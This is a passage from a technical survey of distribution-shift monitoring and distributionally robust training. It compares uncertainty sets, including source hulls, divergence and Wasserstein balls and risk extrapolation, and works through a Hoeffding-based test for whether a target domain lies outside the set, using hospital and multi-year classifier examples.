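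A harmful shift can also go undetected. If the alternatives already disagree as much on the source as on the target, D3M's idealised version detects it about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however many inputs it processes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training a more accurate model, so that the alternatives can disagree less on the source.

### Training losses during test-time adaptation

Some deployed models keep learning from the unlabelled inputs they receive, a practice called test-time adaptation. They do this by minimising a loss that requires no labels. One common loss measures how far the outputs of two copies of the model differ. The student copy changes quickly, while the teacher is a slow-moving average of past students. When the inputs suddenly change, the two copies' outputs tend to diverge and the loss jumps.

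Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid-TTA*, use such a jump while adapting a model that labels street scenes to fog, night, rain and snow. With $L_t$ as the loss on image $t$, they keep a moving threshold

$$\tau_{t+1}=0.999\,\tau_t+0.001\,L_t$$

and declare a shift when $L_t$ exceeds a fixed multiple of $\tau_t$. The model then updates all its parameters for that image. Otherwise it updates only a few.

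Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Faster and Remember More*, compare the two copies' internal features and use a z-score,

$$z=\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $L$ is a smoothed loss and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over a window of 100 values. They declare a shift when $z$ exceeds 1.5, and then blend earlier saved copies back into the model. On images that passed through 15 kinds of corruption in turn, the loss spiked when the corruption changed. The blending reduced the average error from 58.3% to 57.9%. Blending at the best fixed interval gave 58.0%, so there is little evidence that the timing of the trigger mattered much.

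A threshold of 1.5 is low, since about 7% of independent, normally distributed values would exceed it by chance. That rate is tolerable when a false alarm only changes how the model updates, but not when it takes a hospital's classifier out of service.

More fundamentally, these losses measure novelty rather than error, because they compare the model with a recent version of itself without using labels. A change of domain can make the task easier. In Yang and colleagues' sequence, the error fell from 42.6% to 32.6% when the domain changed from fog to altered brightness, then rose to 68.5% when it changed to altered contrast. A trigger that responds to changes of corruption should respond to both.

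The loss can also stay low while the model gets worse. Schirmer and colleagues note that adaptation sometimes collapses, often silently, leaving a model with almost no correct answers. If student and teacher both give every image the same wrong label with full confidence, they agree perfectly and the loss stays low. Both triggers can also miss a slow decline in performance, because they compare the loss with its recent values.

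Schirmer and colleagues' monitor is partly protected against collapse because it keeps some labelled source cases and uses them to reset its uncertainty threshold after each update. A collapsed model would fail on most of those cases. The best threshold would then flag nearly every case, and the estimated risk would rise.

### When the target is unlike every source

The second clinic from the hospital example, where the classifier erred on only 4% of the images from a new scanner, is a hard case for all of these methods. Suppose an error estimator trained on the old images flags 40% of the new ones because they look different. If 3% of the source images were falsely flagged, the monitor would put the error rate at 37% or more. The assumption about false flags has failed by at least 33 percentage points, but this can't be detected without labels from the new scanner.

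Suppose instead that every true label at this clinic were reversed, so that the classifier erred on 96% of the images. A monitor without labels would receive the same data as before and raise an alarm just as often. If it rarely raised an alarm in the first case, it would therefore rarely detect the failure in the second. For familiar images, the source labels give some evidence about which case is more likely, provided the labelling rule has not changed. For the new images, that evidence depends on how well the old rule extends to them.

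This difficulty mostly did not arise in Amoukou and colleagues' experiments. In one, the model was bad at classifying photographs of blond men, and the researchers created a harmful shift by showing it more of them. But the error estimator had trained on a labeled random sample of the photographs, which included blond men, so the shift only changed how common a known group was. The estimator's success there is good evidence that it works on targets that resemble mixtures of the sources, but weak evidence that it would work on a new scanner.

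D3M's limit on false alarms still holds formally, but only because the theory defines a harmful shift by disagreement between models. If equally good models disagree more about the new images, an alarm counts as correct even though the deployed classifier errs on only 4% of them. Such an alarm may be a useful hint that the source data do not cover the inputs, but accuracy cannot be inferred from it with certainty. The triggers used in test-time adaptation have no comparable guarantee.

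Prediction-powered monitoring keeps its original guarantee, since the few true labels come from the new scanner too. The label-maker may be useless on such images, and for up to 60 steps the weight will partly reflect the old images. This makes the estimate noisier and delays the alarm, but does not bias the estimate. Monitoring can also sometimes reuse old labels. Leest and colleagues reproduce observed changes on a labelled baseline. This could work for a known fault, such as a sensor that reports in the wrong unit, even when no source contains such data, but a new scanner is harder to imitate.

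Labelling a small random sample may be enough to show whether the shift is harmful. If doctors labelled 100 of the clinic's images and found four mistakes, an exact 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 1% to 10%, below the 12.5% on the training mix.

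## What the source uncertainty set contains and what worst-case training promises

The clinic with the new scanner falls outside the uncertainty set only because the engineers defined the set as all mixtures of North's and South's cases. A different kind of set could have included it. Researchers have proposed several kinds, and a target well inside one can be infinitely far from the centre of another.

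### The worst-case objective and its bound

For an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ and a class of models $\mathcal F$, a worst-case method solves

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ R_Q(f).$$

For each candidate model, the inner step finds the distribution in the set where that model's risk is highest. The outer step picks the model whose highest risk is lowest.

The highest risk of a model $f$ over the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ is $B(f)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}R_Q(f)$. If the target's distribution belongs to the set, then $R_T(f)\le B(f)$. This upper bound is the only guarantee, and the target risk may be far below it. If the target's distribution is outside the set, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the risk may be higher or lower than $B(f)$.

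Every model has such a ceiling, including one from ordinary training. The classifier for North and South errs on 5% of North's cases and 20% of South's, so its ceiling over all mixtures of the two is 20%. A worst-case method might find a classifier that errs on 12% and 14%, which lowers the ceiling to 14%, but a clinic whose patients resemble North's would see fewer errors with the first classifier. Worst-case training can therefore raise the loss on a particular target even when the uncertainty set covers that target. GroupDRO's poor results in *Wild-Time* do not contradict the theory, because the later years may have been outside the set, and even inside it the method guarantees only a ceiling.

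### The source hull

The source hull is the set of all weighted mixtures of the source distributions $P_1,\dots,P_K$:

$$\mathcal U_{\text{hull}}=\Bigl\{\sum_{k=1}^K q_kP_k\ :\ q_k\ge 0,\ \sum_{k=1}^K q_k=1\Bigr\}.$$

Group DRO is worst-case training over this set, with groups as the source domains. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) chose this set because training over a broader one can prepare a model for implausible distributions.

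The hull includes the clinic that drew nine-tenths of its patients from South's population but excludes the clinic with the new scanner. It also excludes some targets that seem to lie between the sources. Suppose every image from year 1 has a brightness of 10 and every image from year 2 has a brightness of 20. A later year in which every image has a brightness of 15 is not a mixture of the two, because a mixture contains only images with a brightness of 10 or 20.

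The highest risk over the hull equals the highest source risk. To prove it, take any mixture $Q=\sum_k q_kP_k$. Drawing a case from $Q$ amounts to choosing domain $k$ with probability $q_k$ and then drawing a case from it, so the expected loss is the weighted average of the parts:

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_{k=1}^K q_kR_k(f)\ \le\ \max_k R_k(f).$$

The inequality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Putting all the weight on the worst source gives equality, and that source is in the hull. The two maxima are therefore equal for every model $f$.

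This result removes the need to search through infinitely many mixtures. If the four source years' error rates of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.14 were exact, the highest error rate for any mixture of those years would be 0.14.

The proof needs a loss computed one case at a time. AUROC does not qualify because it compares pairs of patients, and a mixture creates pairs with patients from different domains. Suppose all sick patients score 0.9 and all healthy ones 0.8 at one hospital, while at another they score 0.3 and 0.2. The AUROC is 1 in each hospital but 0.75 in an equal mixture, because the second hospital's sick patients rank below the first hospital's healthy ones.

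### Worst-group training loss and worst-group test loss

The theorem concerns true risks, while group DRO minimises the highest average training loss across groups. Sagawa and colleagues showed on three datasets that the two can differ widely. One dataset, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The other two tasks were to classify celebrities' hair colour, where blond men are rare, and to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, where words such as "never" are misleading cues.

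The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, on the worst group.

| Task | Restraint on fitting | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Hair colour | standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Hair colour | strong penalty on large weights | 37.8 | 86.7 |
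| Hair colour | early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Sentence pairs | standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Sentence pairs | early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, the networks classified at least 99% of the training cases in every group correctly, whichever method trained them. The highest group training loss was therefore close to zero, so the worst-case objective had almost nothing left to reduce. Stronger regularisation stopped the networks from memorising the training cases, and group DRO then fitted the hard groups better than ordinary training did. With early stopping, this focus on the hard groups lowered group DRO's average accuracy by between about half a percentage point and three points.

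Even with the strong penalty, the Waterbirds model's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test cases than on training cases for the smallest group and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding an allowance of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the number of cases in the group and $C$ is chosen by tuning.

### Regret and unequal noise

When worst-case training minimizes the largest squared error across sources, one source can determine the model just because its labels are noisy. Suppose $x^2$ averages 1 at two sites. At site A the label is $2x$ plus noise of variance 1, and at site B it is $4x$ plus noise of variance 6. A model that predicts $bx$ has a squared error of $(b-2)^2+1$ at A and $(b-4)^2+6$ at B. The larger error is lowest at $b=4$, where it is 6, so worst-case training fits B's relation exactly and A's has no influence.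 Regret, or excess risk, subtracts the noise that no model could remove, which leaves $(b-2)^2$ and $(b-4)^2$. The larger regret is lowest at $b=3$, where both sites have a regret of 1.

Freni and colleagues proved that the maximum-risk theorem also holds for regret with squared error. The earlier proof does not carry over directly, because the regret on a mixture is generally not the average of the regrets on its parts. But it cannot be higher than that average:

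$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal E_Q(f)&=\sum_k q_kR_k(f)-\min_{g\in\mathcal F}\sum_k q_kR_k(g)\\&\le\sum_k q_k\Bigl(R_k(f)-\min_{g\in\mathcal F}R_k(g)\Bigr)\ \le\ \max_k\mathcal E_k(f).\end{aligned}$$

The first inequality holds because the mixture's reference model $g$ must fit every part at once, whereas each source can have its own. The gap can be large. On an equal mixture of A and B, the model $3x$ has zero regret because no single model does better there, even though its regret at each site is 1.

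If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, the regret guarantee extends to a larger set, which contains every target whose average label for each input is a weighted average of the sources' average labels, with the same weights for all inputs. A site where the label is $3x$ plus a little noise belongs to this set. It is not a mixture of A and B, because in a mixture some cases would follow $2x$ and others $4x$. Freni and colleagues showed that the highest regret over the larger set still equals the highest source regret, as long as the model class contains the weighted averages of the source relations.

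For squared error, the same statement is true if the noise variance is constant across domains. It can fail otherwise, because squared error includes noise and the condition on average labels doesn't limit noise. For example, if a target's label is $4x$ plus noise of variance 20, its average labels match those of site B, so it belongs to the larger set. The model $4x$ has zero regret on this target, but its squared error is 20, far above its highest source risk of 6.

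### Mixed label relations with the target's own inputs

Engineers often have plenty of unlabelled inputs from the target. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use them to define a set that holds the target's input distribution $Q_X$ fixed and lets only the relation of label to input vary:

$$\mathcal U(Q_X)=\Bigl\{(Q_X,\,Q_{Y\mid X})\ :\ Q_{Y\mid X}=\sum_k q_k\,P^{(k)}_{Y\mid X}\Bigr\},$$

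where the $q_k$ are again weights that sum to 1.

This set can include a target whose mix of patients no mixture of the sources could produce. It excludes a target where a new clinical guideline has changed doctors' diagnoses, unless the new relation between patients' features and diagnoses is a mixture of the old ones.

The ceiling now depends on the target. Suppose 20% of cases were difficult in every source year, and in year 4 the classifier misclassified 10% of the easy cases and 30% of the difficult ones. Its error rate that year was $0.8\times0.10+0.2\times0.30=0.14$. If 60% of the target's cases are difficult, the same label relation gives an error rate of $0.4\times0.10+0.6\times0.30=0.22$. The ceiling over the new set is therefore at least 0.22, even though no source year had an error rate above 0.14. The maximum-risk theorem still applies, but to the sources' label relations combined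 with the target's inputs.

Neither this set nor the source hull generally contains the other. In an ordinary mixture of two hospitals, old patients may come mostly from South and young ones mostly from North, so the weights on the two hospitals' label relations vary with the input, whereas Wang and colleagues' set uses the same weights for every input. The two sets coincide when all domains have the same input distribution.

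Wang and colleagues train for reward, which is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero. The robust model is the weighted average of the source models that lies closest to zero, which is $2x$ for sites A and B. Changing only the risk moves the slope from 4 under squared error to 3 under regret and 2 under reward. When the sources share one effect but another varies around zero from source to source, the reward version keeps the shared effect and drops the other. Engineers who have some idea of the right weights can restrict the set to weights near them, which gives a less cautious model but covers fewer targets.

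A small sample of target inputs may represent $Q_X$ poorly. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) therefore also let each observed input move by up to a fixed distance. They estimate one label relation per source and keep the weights near a reference (equal weights in their experiments). When there is only one source, they create several artificial ones by repeated random sampling, hoping that some will resemble hidden subpopulations.

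The definition uses each hospital's relation between label and image, but the hospitals' data do not determine that relation for images they never produced, such as those from the new scanner. A fitted model will still predict labels for these images, but only by extrapolating. Knowing the target's inputs therefore does not solve the problem.

### Balls around the source distribution

A ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance of a central one, usually that of the pooled source data. Its contents depend heavily on the distance measure.

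The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution $Q$ from the source distribution $P$ is

$$D(Q\Vert P)=\mathbb E_Q\Bigl[\ln\frac{dQ}{dP}\Bigr],$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ makes a case more or less common than $P$ does. If $Q$ gives positive probability to a kind of input that $P$ never produces, that factor is infinite and so is the divergence. This is true even if only one image in a thousand comes from the new scanner. A ball of any finite radius therefore contains only reweighted versions of the source data. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study a whole family of such divergences and make this restriction part of the definition.

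A divergence ball needs no domain labels, so training over it can protect subpopulations that nobody has identified. But it contains many more reweightings than the source hull. If the four source years are pooled equally, no mixture of them can make any kind of case more than four times as common as it is in the pool, so the divergence of a mixture from the pool is at most $\ln 4$, about 1.39. A ball of that radius around the pool contains the entire hull, but also distributions that concentrate on the classifier's mistakes within each year. The highest error rate over the ball is therefore about 0.84, compared with 0.14 over the hull.

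Duchi and Namkoong showed that the ceiling over a divergence ball depends only on how losses are distributed on the source. For the chi-squared divergence, with radius $\rho$, it is

$$\min_{\eta}\ \Bigl\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\bigl(\mathbb E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]\bigr)^{1/2}+\eta\Bigr\},$$

where $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a case's loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it does not. Losses below $\eta$ make no difference. Worst-case training over such a ball thus improves the model on its hardest source cases, at some cost to the average. Duchi and Namkoong leave the right choice of divergence and radius as an open question. They suggest splitting the training data into deliberately unlike validation sets and seeing which choice does well on them.

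The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. An uncertainty set based on this distance can include new inputs if they are close enough to old ones. Suppose a sensor always reads 0 at one site and 10 at another, and the pooled data contain equal numbers of readings from each.

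| Target | Source hull | Kullback–Leibler divergence from the pool | Wasserstein distance from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of readings at 0 and 90% at 10 | inside | 0.37 | 4 |
| Half the readings at 1 and half at 11 | outside | infinite | 1 |

A Wasserstein ball of radius 2 includes the recalibrated sensor but excludes the changed mix of sites, while the hull does the reverse. Kim and colleagues point out that small balls in general can exclude such mixes, because a target made of familiar subpopulations in new proportions can be far from the source by standard distances.

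Wasserstein balls also have the advantage that they can contain a continuous true distribution even when the centre is a finite sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a Kullback–Leibler ball around a sample cannot. They measure the divergence in the opposite direction from Duchi and Namkoong, so every member of the ball must give positive probability to each sampled point, which a continuous distribution does not. A ball that uses Duchi and Namkoong's direction also excludes continuous distributions, because its members can only reweight the sampled points.

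Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a radius at which a Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with any chosen probability, provided that extreme values are rare enough. For data with $m>2$ dimensions and a large sample of $N$ cases, this radius shrinks only in proportion to $N^{-1/m}$. In ten dimensions, halving it takes 1,024 times as much data. They call the formula overcautious in practice and recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or a similar method. The guarantee covers only sampling error, since it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. To protect against a shifted target, the radius must be at least as large as the shift, which cannot be determined from the source sample.

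### Extrapolated mixtures with negative weights

Successive years often differ in a consistent direction. If older patients made up 20% of cases in one year and 60% in the next, a mixture of the two years can contain at most 60% older patients. A weight of 1.5 on the second year and −0.5 on the first gives 80%, which continues the trend.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) builds a worst-case method, REx, on such combinations. The weights $\lambda_k$ must still sum to 1, but each may fall as low as a chosen limit $\lambda_{\min}$, which can be negative. The ceiling has a simple formula:

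$$\max_{\lambda}\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_kR_k(f)=(1-K\lambda_{\min})\max_kR_k(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{k=1}^KR_k(f).$$

The maximum is reached by giving every domain the minimum weight and adding the remaining weight to the worst one. With $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$, the four source years receive weights of −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 2.5, so the maximum is $3\times0.14-0.5\times0.47=0.185$. With $\lambda_{\min}=0$, the maximum is the highest source risk, as in group DRO.

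Some of these combinations are not probability distributions. If a kind of case fell from 40% in the first year to 10% in the second, the weights −0.5 and 1.5 would give it a probability of −5%. The formula still returns a number, but no data could match that combination. The combinations that are valid distributions contain only inputs that some source produced, so the REx set does not include data from the new scanner either.

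As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls, the method penalises differences between the source risks more heavily, and in the limit it requires them all to be equal. Penalising these differences helped in one test on images of coloured digits, where colour predicted the label better than shape did in the training domains. The strength of the link between colour and label varied across domains, so a model that relied on colour had unequal risks. A model trained with a variant of REx that penalises the variance of the risks learned to use shape instead, and it still worked when the link was reversed.

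The drawback is that the method cannot distinguish a domain that the model fits badly from one that is hard for any model. If year 4 is harder for any model, equalising the risks may require doing worse on year 1.

### Domains as random draws

Each of these sets guarantees a bound if the target belongs to it. Alternatively, one can treat the domains as random draws from a population and accept a bound that holds with high probability. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) argue for this approach in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, because models trained for the average domain can fail badly on some domains, while models trained for the worst domain are built for cases that rarely occur.

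A model's risk is then itself a random quantity that depends on which domain turns up. Quantile risk minimisation chooses the model with the lowest $\alpha$-quantile of risk:

$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{such that}\quad\Pr_{\text{domain}}\bigl(R_{\text{domain}}(f)\le t\bigr)\ge\alpha .$$

With $\alpha=0.95$, the bound $t$ holds for 95% of domains in the population. With $\alpha=0.5$, the method minimises the median risk, and with $\alpha=1$, it minimises the worst-case risk, excluding domains with zero probability.

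Under this view, the highest source risk is a weaker bound than it looks. If five years' risks were independent draws from one continuous distribution, the fifth would exceed the highest of the first four with probability 1/5. Lowering that probability to 5% would take 19 source domains. It is probably higher for a model trained on the source domains, because training fits the model to them.

Since the population of domains is unknown, Eastwood and colleagues estimate the distribution of risk from the source risks and smooth it, so that its upper tail extends beyond the highest source risk. For the four source years, one standard smoothing rule puts the 95% quantile at about 0.152. With only four points, that figure depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers of domains and of cases per domain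 both grow, but they acknowledge that a tight bound requires many domains.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the uncertainty set itself. Its method, RooD-SO, is for decisions such as how much of a new coffee product to stock when only the sales of existing products are known. It constructs the set in three steps.

1. It represents each source distribution as a point in an abstract space, where nearby points stand for similar distributions.
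2. It fits a small ball around these points, leaving out at most a chosen fraction $\nu$ of them.
3. It adds a margin $\gamma$ to the squared radius. The uncertainty set is every distribution whose point falls inside the enlarged ball.

Unlike the hull, this set can leave out an extreme source, even though that source supplied training data. It can also include distributions with inputs not seen in training. In one illustration, each distribution was uniform over a small square, and the squares' centres were scattered over a tilted ellipse. With ten sources, the learned set followed the ellipse fairly closely, whereas Wasserstein balls spread equally in all directions. The hull of the samples contained none of the possible squares, because a mixture of samples contains only points already observed.

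Suppose the target and the $M$ sources are independent draws from the same population, and each source supplies $n$ cases. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the source data, the probability that a new target falls outside the set is at most

$$\nu+\frac{6C}{\gamma\sqrt M}+\frac{4C}{\gamma\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}},$$

where $C$ is a constant of the chosen measure of similarity. Whenever the target is inside, its expected loss is at most the ceiling over the set, for every possible decision at once.

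This bound is uninformative when there are few domains. With a Gaussian measure of similarity, $C=1$, and a margin of $\gamma=2$ already admits every distribution. Even with that margin, four sources make the second term 1.5, which is too large to limit a probability. With $\gamma=0.5$, reducing that term to 0.05 would take 57,600 source domains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can be very conservative when sources are few and do not recommend using them to choose $\nu$ or $\gamma$. They report good results in stocking and investment problems with small or moderate numbers of sources, and these results are better evidence for the method than the bound.

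When domains are ordered, assuming that they are independent draws is a bigger problem than having few of them. Coffee products may plausibly be independent draws from one population, but each year tends to develop out of the one before. If older patients' share of cases has risen every year, next year's share will probably be higher than in any source year. A bound that holds for 95% of draws from a fixed population may then fail in far more than 5% of years.

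## When a high loss proves that the target lies outside the set

*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking a model's losses across ordered domains. It suggests that a change in the losses can reveal a distribution shift and that, with a worst-case method, a "sharp degradation" may also indicate that the target has left the uncertainty set. High losses can prove that the target is outside the set, under conditions that engineers can mostly check. Sharpness matters much less, because the proof depends on whether the loss has passed a certain level. A loss can pass that level gradually over many years, or rise sharply without reaching it.

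### The argument

As before, let $B(f)$ be the highest risk of the model $f$ over the uncertainty set. The argument has two premises.

1. If the target's distribution belongs to the set, then $R_T(f)\le B(f)$.
2. The target's risk is higher than that: $R_T(f)>B(f)$.

If both are true, the target's distribution does not belong to the set.

The first premise holds for every model because it is the definition of a maximum, but training affects how useful the argument is. The ordinary classifier has an error rate of at most 20% on any mixture of North and South, so an error rate of 17% at a third hospital doesn't show whether that hospital is such a mixture. The worst-case classifier has an error rate of at most 14% on any mixture, so the same 17% would prove that the third hospital is not one.

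$B(f)$ is hard to compute for many sets, but for the source hull it equals the highest source risk, which engineers can estimate from held-out cases. They therefore have to compare year 7's error rate with year 4's.

Fries and colleagues proved a stronger result for principal component analysis, a method that summarises many measurements by a few directions. Its loss is the squared error in reconstructing the measurements from the summary. For data centred at zero, this loss depends only on the covariance matrix, so the highest source loss is also the maximum over the much larger set of all distributions whose covariance matrix is a weighted average of the sources' matrices. A target loss above that maximum proves that the target is not a mixture of the sources and does not have the same covariance matrix as any such mixture.

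### Comparing like with like

Mistakes are likely with the second premise, which requires both risks to belong to the same frozen model. In one simulation, Fries and colleagues drew 50 targets from inside the hull of five source covariance matrices and plotted two models' losses on them, with a line at the worst-case model's highest source loss. The worst-case model stayed below the line on every target, but the model fitted to the pooled data went above it on several, even though all the targets were inside the set. The correct bound for the pooled model was its own highest source loss, which must have been at least as high as its loss on any of the 50 targets. Engineers make the same mistake if they retrain a classifier after year 4 and keep using the old model's highest source loss as the bound.

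The source risks must also come from held-out cases. For the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard settings, training cases would give a ceiling of 1% or less, so fresh cases from the same groups would appear to lie outside the set. The ceiling would also be somewhat too low if it came from held-out cases that engineers had used to choose the model, especially if they chose it for its low worst-source loss.

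As in the running-risk test, the labelled target cases must be representative of the target. If only doubtful cases are labelled, a high error rate proves at most that the doubtful cases of year 7 are not a mixture of ordinary cases from earlier years, and there was no reason to expect that they would be.

Finally, the right ceiling depends on the set. For Freni and colleagues' larger set, which limits only the average labels, the highest source risk is not a ceiling on squared error when noise levels differ. To prove that the target lies outside this set, the engineers would have to show that its regret exceeds every source's regret, under the conditions of that theorem.

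### The maximum-source-loss test

The true risks are unknown, so the test compares an upper bound on the ceiling with a lower bound on the target risk. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives both bounds once the engineers choose error allowances $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$.

1. For each source domain $k$, with average loss $\hat r_k$ on $n_k$ held-out cases, they compute
$$U_k=\hat r_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_S)}{2n_k}}.$$
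The largest of these, $U$, is the source limit.
2. They divide $\delta_T$ among the target domains. For target domain $j$, with allowance $\delta_j$ and $m_j$ labelled cases, they compute
$$L_j=\hat r_j-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_j)}{2m_j}}.$$
3. They declare domain $j$ uncovered if $L_j>U$. Otherwise they reach no verdict.

The probability of ever declaring a covered domain uncovered is at most $\delta_S+\delta_T$. If the bound for the source with the highest true risk holds, then $U$ is at least that risk, which is the ceiling $B(f)$. If domain $j$ is covered and its own bound also holds, then $L_j\le R_j\le B(f)\le U$, so the test does not declare it uncovered. A false verdict therefore requires one of these two bounds to fail. The argument needs only one source's bound to hold, so the engineers need not divide $\delta_S$ among the sources.

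In the seven-year example, suppose both allowances are 0.025 and the target allowance is split equally across the three later years. Each source year has 2,000 held-out cases, so the source margin is $\sqrt{\ln 40/4000}=0.030$. Each target year has 500 cases and an allowance of 0.0083, so the target margin is $\sqrt{\ln 120/1000}=0.069$.

| Year | Error rate | Lower bound | Source limit | Verdict |
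|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.081 | 0.170 | none |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.091 | 0.170 | none |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.191 | 0.170 | uncovered |

Year 7 is therefore outside the source hull, according to a procedure that is wrong at most 5% of the time. No mixture of the old years can explain an error rate of 0.26, and an unlucky sample is a very poor explanation. Years 5 and 6 may be inside or outside the hull. Their error rates are higher than year 4's, but not by enough to show that they are outside.

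Sharing the allowance over three years assumes that the engineers planned to stop after year 7. If they plan to go on indefinitely, they can give the $j$-th target year an allowance of $0.025/(j(j+1))$, since these add up to 0.025 over an endless sequence. Year 7's lower bound then falls to 0.181, which is still above the limit.

Hoeffding's inequality makes the test rather insensitive. With 500 labels, the classifier has to make at least 120 mistakes, an error rate of 0.24, before the test can show that the target lies outside the set. Exact binomial bounds would put the source limit at about 0.156 and year 7's lower bound at about 0.21, leaving a wider gap between them.

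The conclusion that year 7 lies outside the set also applies only to the hull. If the engineers had chosen the risk-extrapolation set with a minimum weight of −0.5, the ceiling computed from the estimated source risks would be 0.185. That ceiling multiplies year 4's risk and its sampling error by 2.5, so the upper limit on the ceiling is about 0.265. This is above the observed rate of 0.26, so the test could not place year 7 outside that set. The Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $\ln 4$ has a ceiling of about 0.84, so hardly any realistic error rate would prove that the target lies outside it.

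### Harm and exit have different thresholds

Podkopaev and Ramdas' test can raise an alarm for a year inside the hull because its baseline is the average source risk (0.1175 in the seven-year example), not the highest (0.14). *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also measures harm against the expected loss on the source distribution.

The two standards can also disagree the other way. If a hospital tolerates an increase of 0.10, a year with a risk of 0.18 is benign, even though no mixture of the source years could produce that risk.

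A harmful-shift alarm proves that at least one target year lay outside the hull if the tolerance is at least the difference between the highest source risk and the average source risk, which is 0.0225 here. If every target year were in the hull, their average would be too, because a mixture of mixtures is itself a mixture. The alarm doesn't identify which year lay outside, because it tests the running average. Averaging can also weaken the evidence. In the example, the lower bound on the running risk at the end of year 7 was only about 0.136, because years 5 and 6 diluted the evidence that year 7 provides when tested alone.

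### Jumps inside the set and exits without a jump

Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases from one source and 30% from another. In one year the harder source supplies 5% of the cases, and in the next it supplies 95%. The model's error rate goes from

$$0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.30=0.0625\quad\text{to}\quad0.05\times0.05+0.95\times0.30=0.2875.$$

With 500 labels in each year, this rise is nearly ten standard errors, and the error rate has more than quadrupled. Yet both years are mixtures of the sources. A hospital could see a similar rise if it closed one clinic and took over another's patients.

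The size of a jump in risk proves that a domain is uncovered only if it exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest source risks, which is 0.25 for this model. Two covered domains cannot differ by more than this gap, so a larger jump means that at least one of the two neighbouring domains is uncovered. For the seven-year classifier the gap is only 0.04, and the risk rose by 0.10 from year 6 to year 7. But comparing the jump with the gap takes four noisy estimates, while comparing levels takes two. By the usual normal approximation, the jump exceeds the gap by 2.2 standard errors, while year 7's error rate exceeds year 4's by 5.7, so engineers who have the levels have little reason to use the jump.

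The target can also leave the set without a jump in the error rate. Suppose the error rate had risen from 0.14 by 0.01 a year instead of jumping in year 7. With 500 labels, each step is less than half a standard error, so no year would look sharply worse than the last. But every year from the first rise onward is outside the hull, since its risk is above 0.14. Without sampling noise, the test with the endless schedule of allowances would establish that the target is outside in the thirteenth year, at an error rate of 0.27.

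A distribution can also leave the uncertainty set without raising the loss. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a hospital's blood-culture model from October 2021 to September 2022. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease absent from the model's training data. The model's AUROC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from earlier validations, its Brier score was steady at 0.10, and control charts showed no violation all year. The COVID-19 patients were certainly outside any mixture of the training data, and so was the year's data as a whole. Predictions may have been worse for those 328 people, but the monitored averages did not show it. Kore and colleagues also concluded from their chest X-rays that performance alone is a poor proxy for drift.

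### Low losses and second models

A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the source risks, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them either. A target risk below every source risk therefore also proves that the target lies outside the set.

At the clinic with the new scanner, for example, the classifier erred on 4% of images, compared with 5% at North and 20% at South. If 4% is the true rate, that is enough to prove that the clinic is not a mixture of the two hospitals. But even if North's rate were known exactly, the engineers would need about 1,500 labelled images to separate 4% from 5% by two standard errors. They would also have little incentive to collect them, because people rarely investigate a model that does better than expected.

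Regret is an exception. Regret above every source's proves that the target lies outside the hull, but regret below every source's does not, because a mixture of the sources can also have lower regret than any of them, as happened with the model $3x$ on an equal mixture of sites A and B.

One model's risk is a single number, and any value between the lowest and highest source risks is compatible with coverage. A second model can narrow this down. Suppose model 1 has risks of 0.10 and 0.20 on two sources, and model 2 has risks of 0.20 and 0.10. If a target is a mixture with weight $q$ on the second source, the risks must be

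$$R^{(1)}=0.10+0.10q,\qquad R^{(2)}=0.20-0.10q.$$

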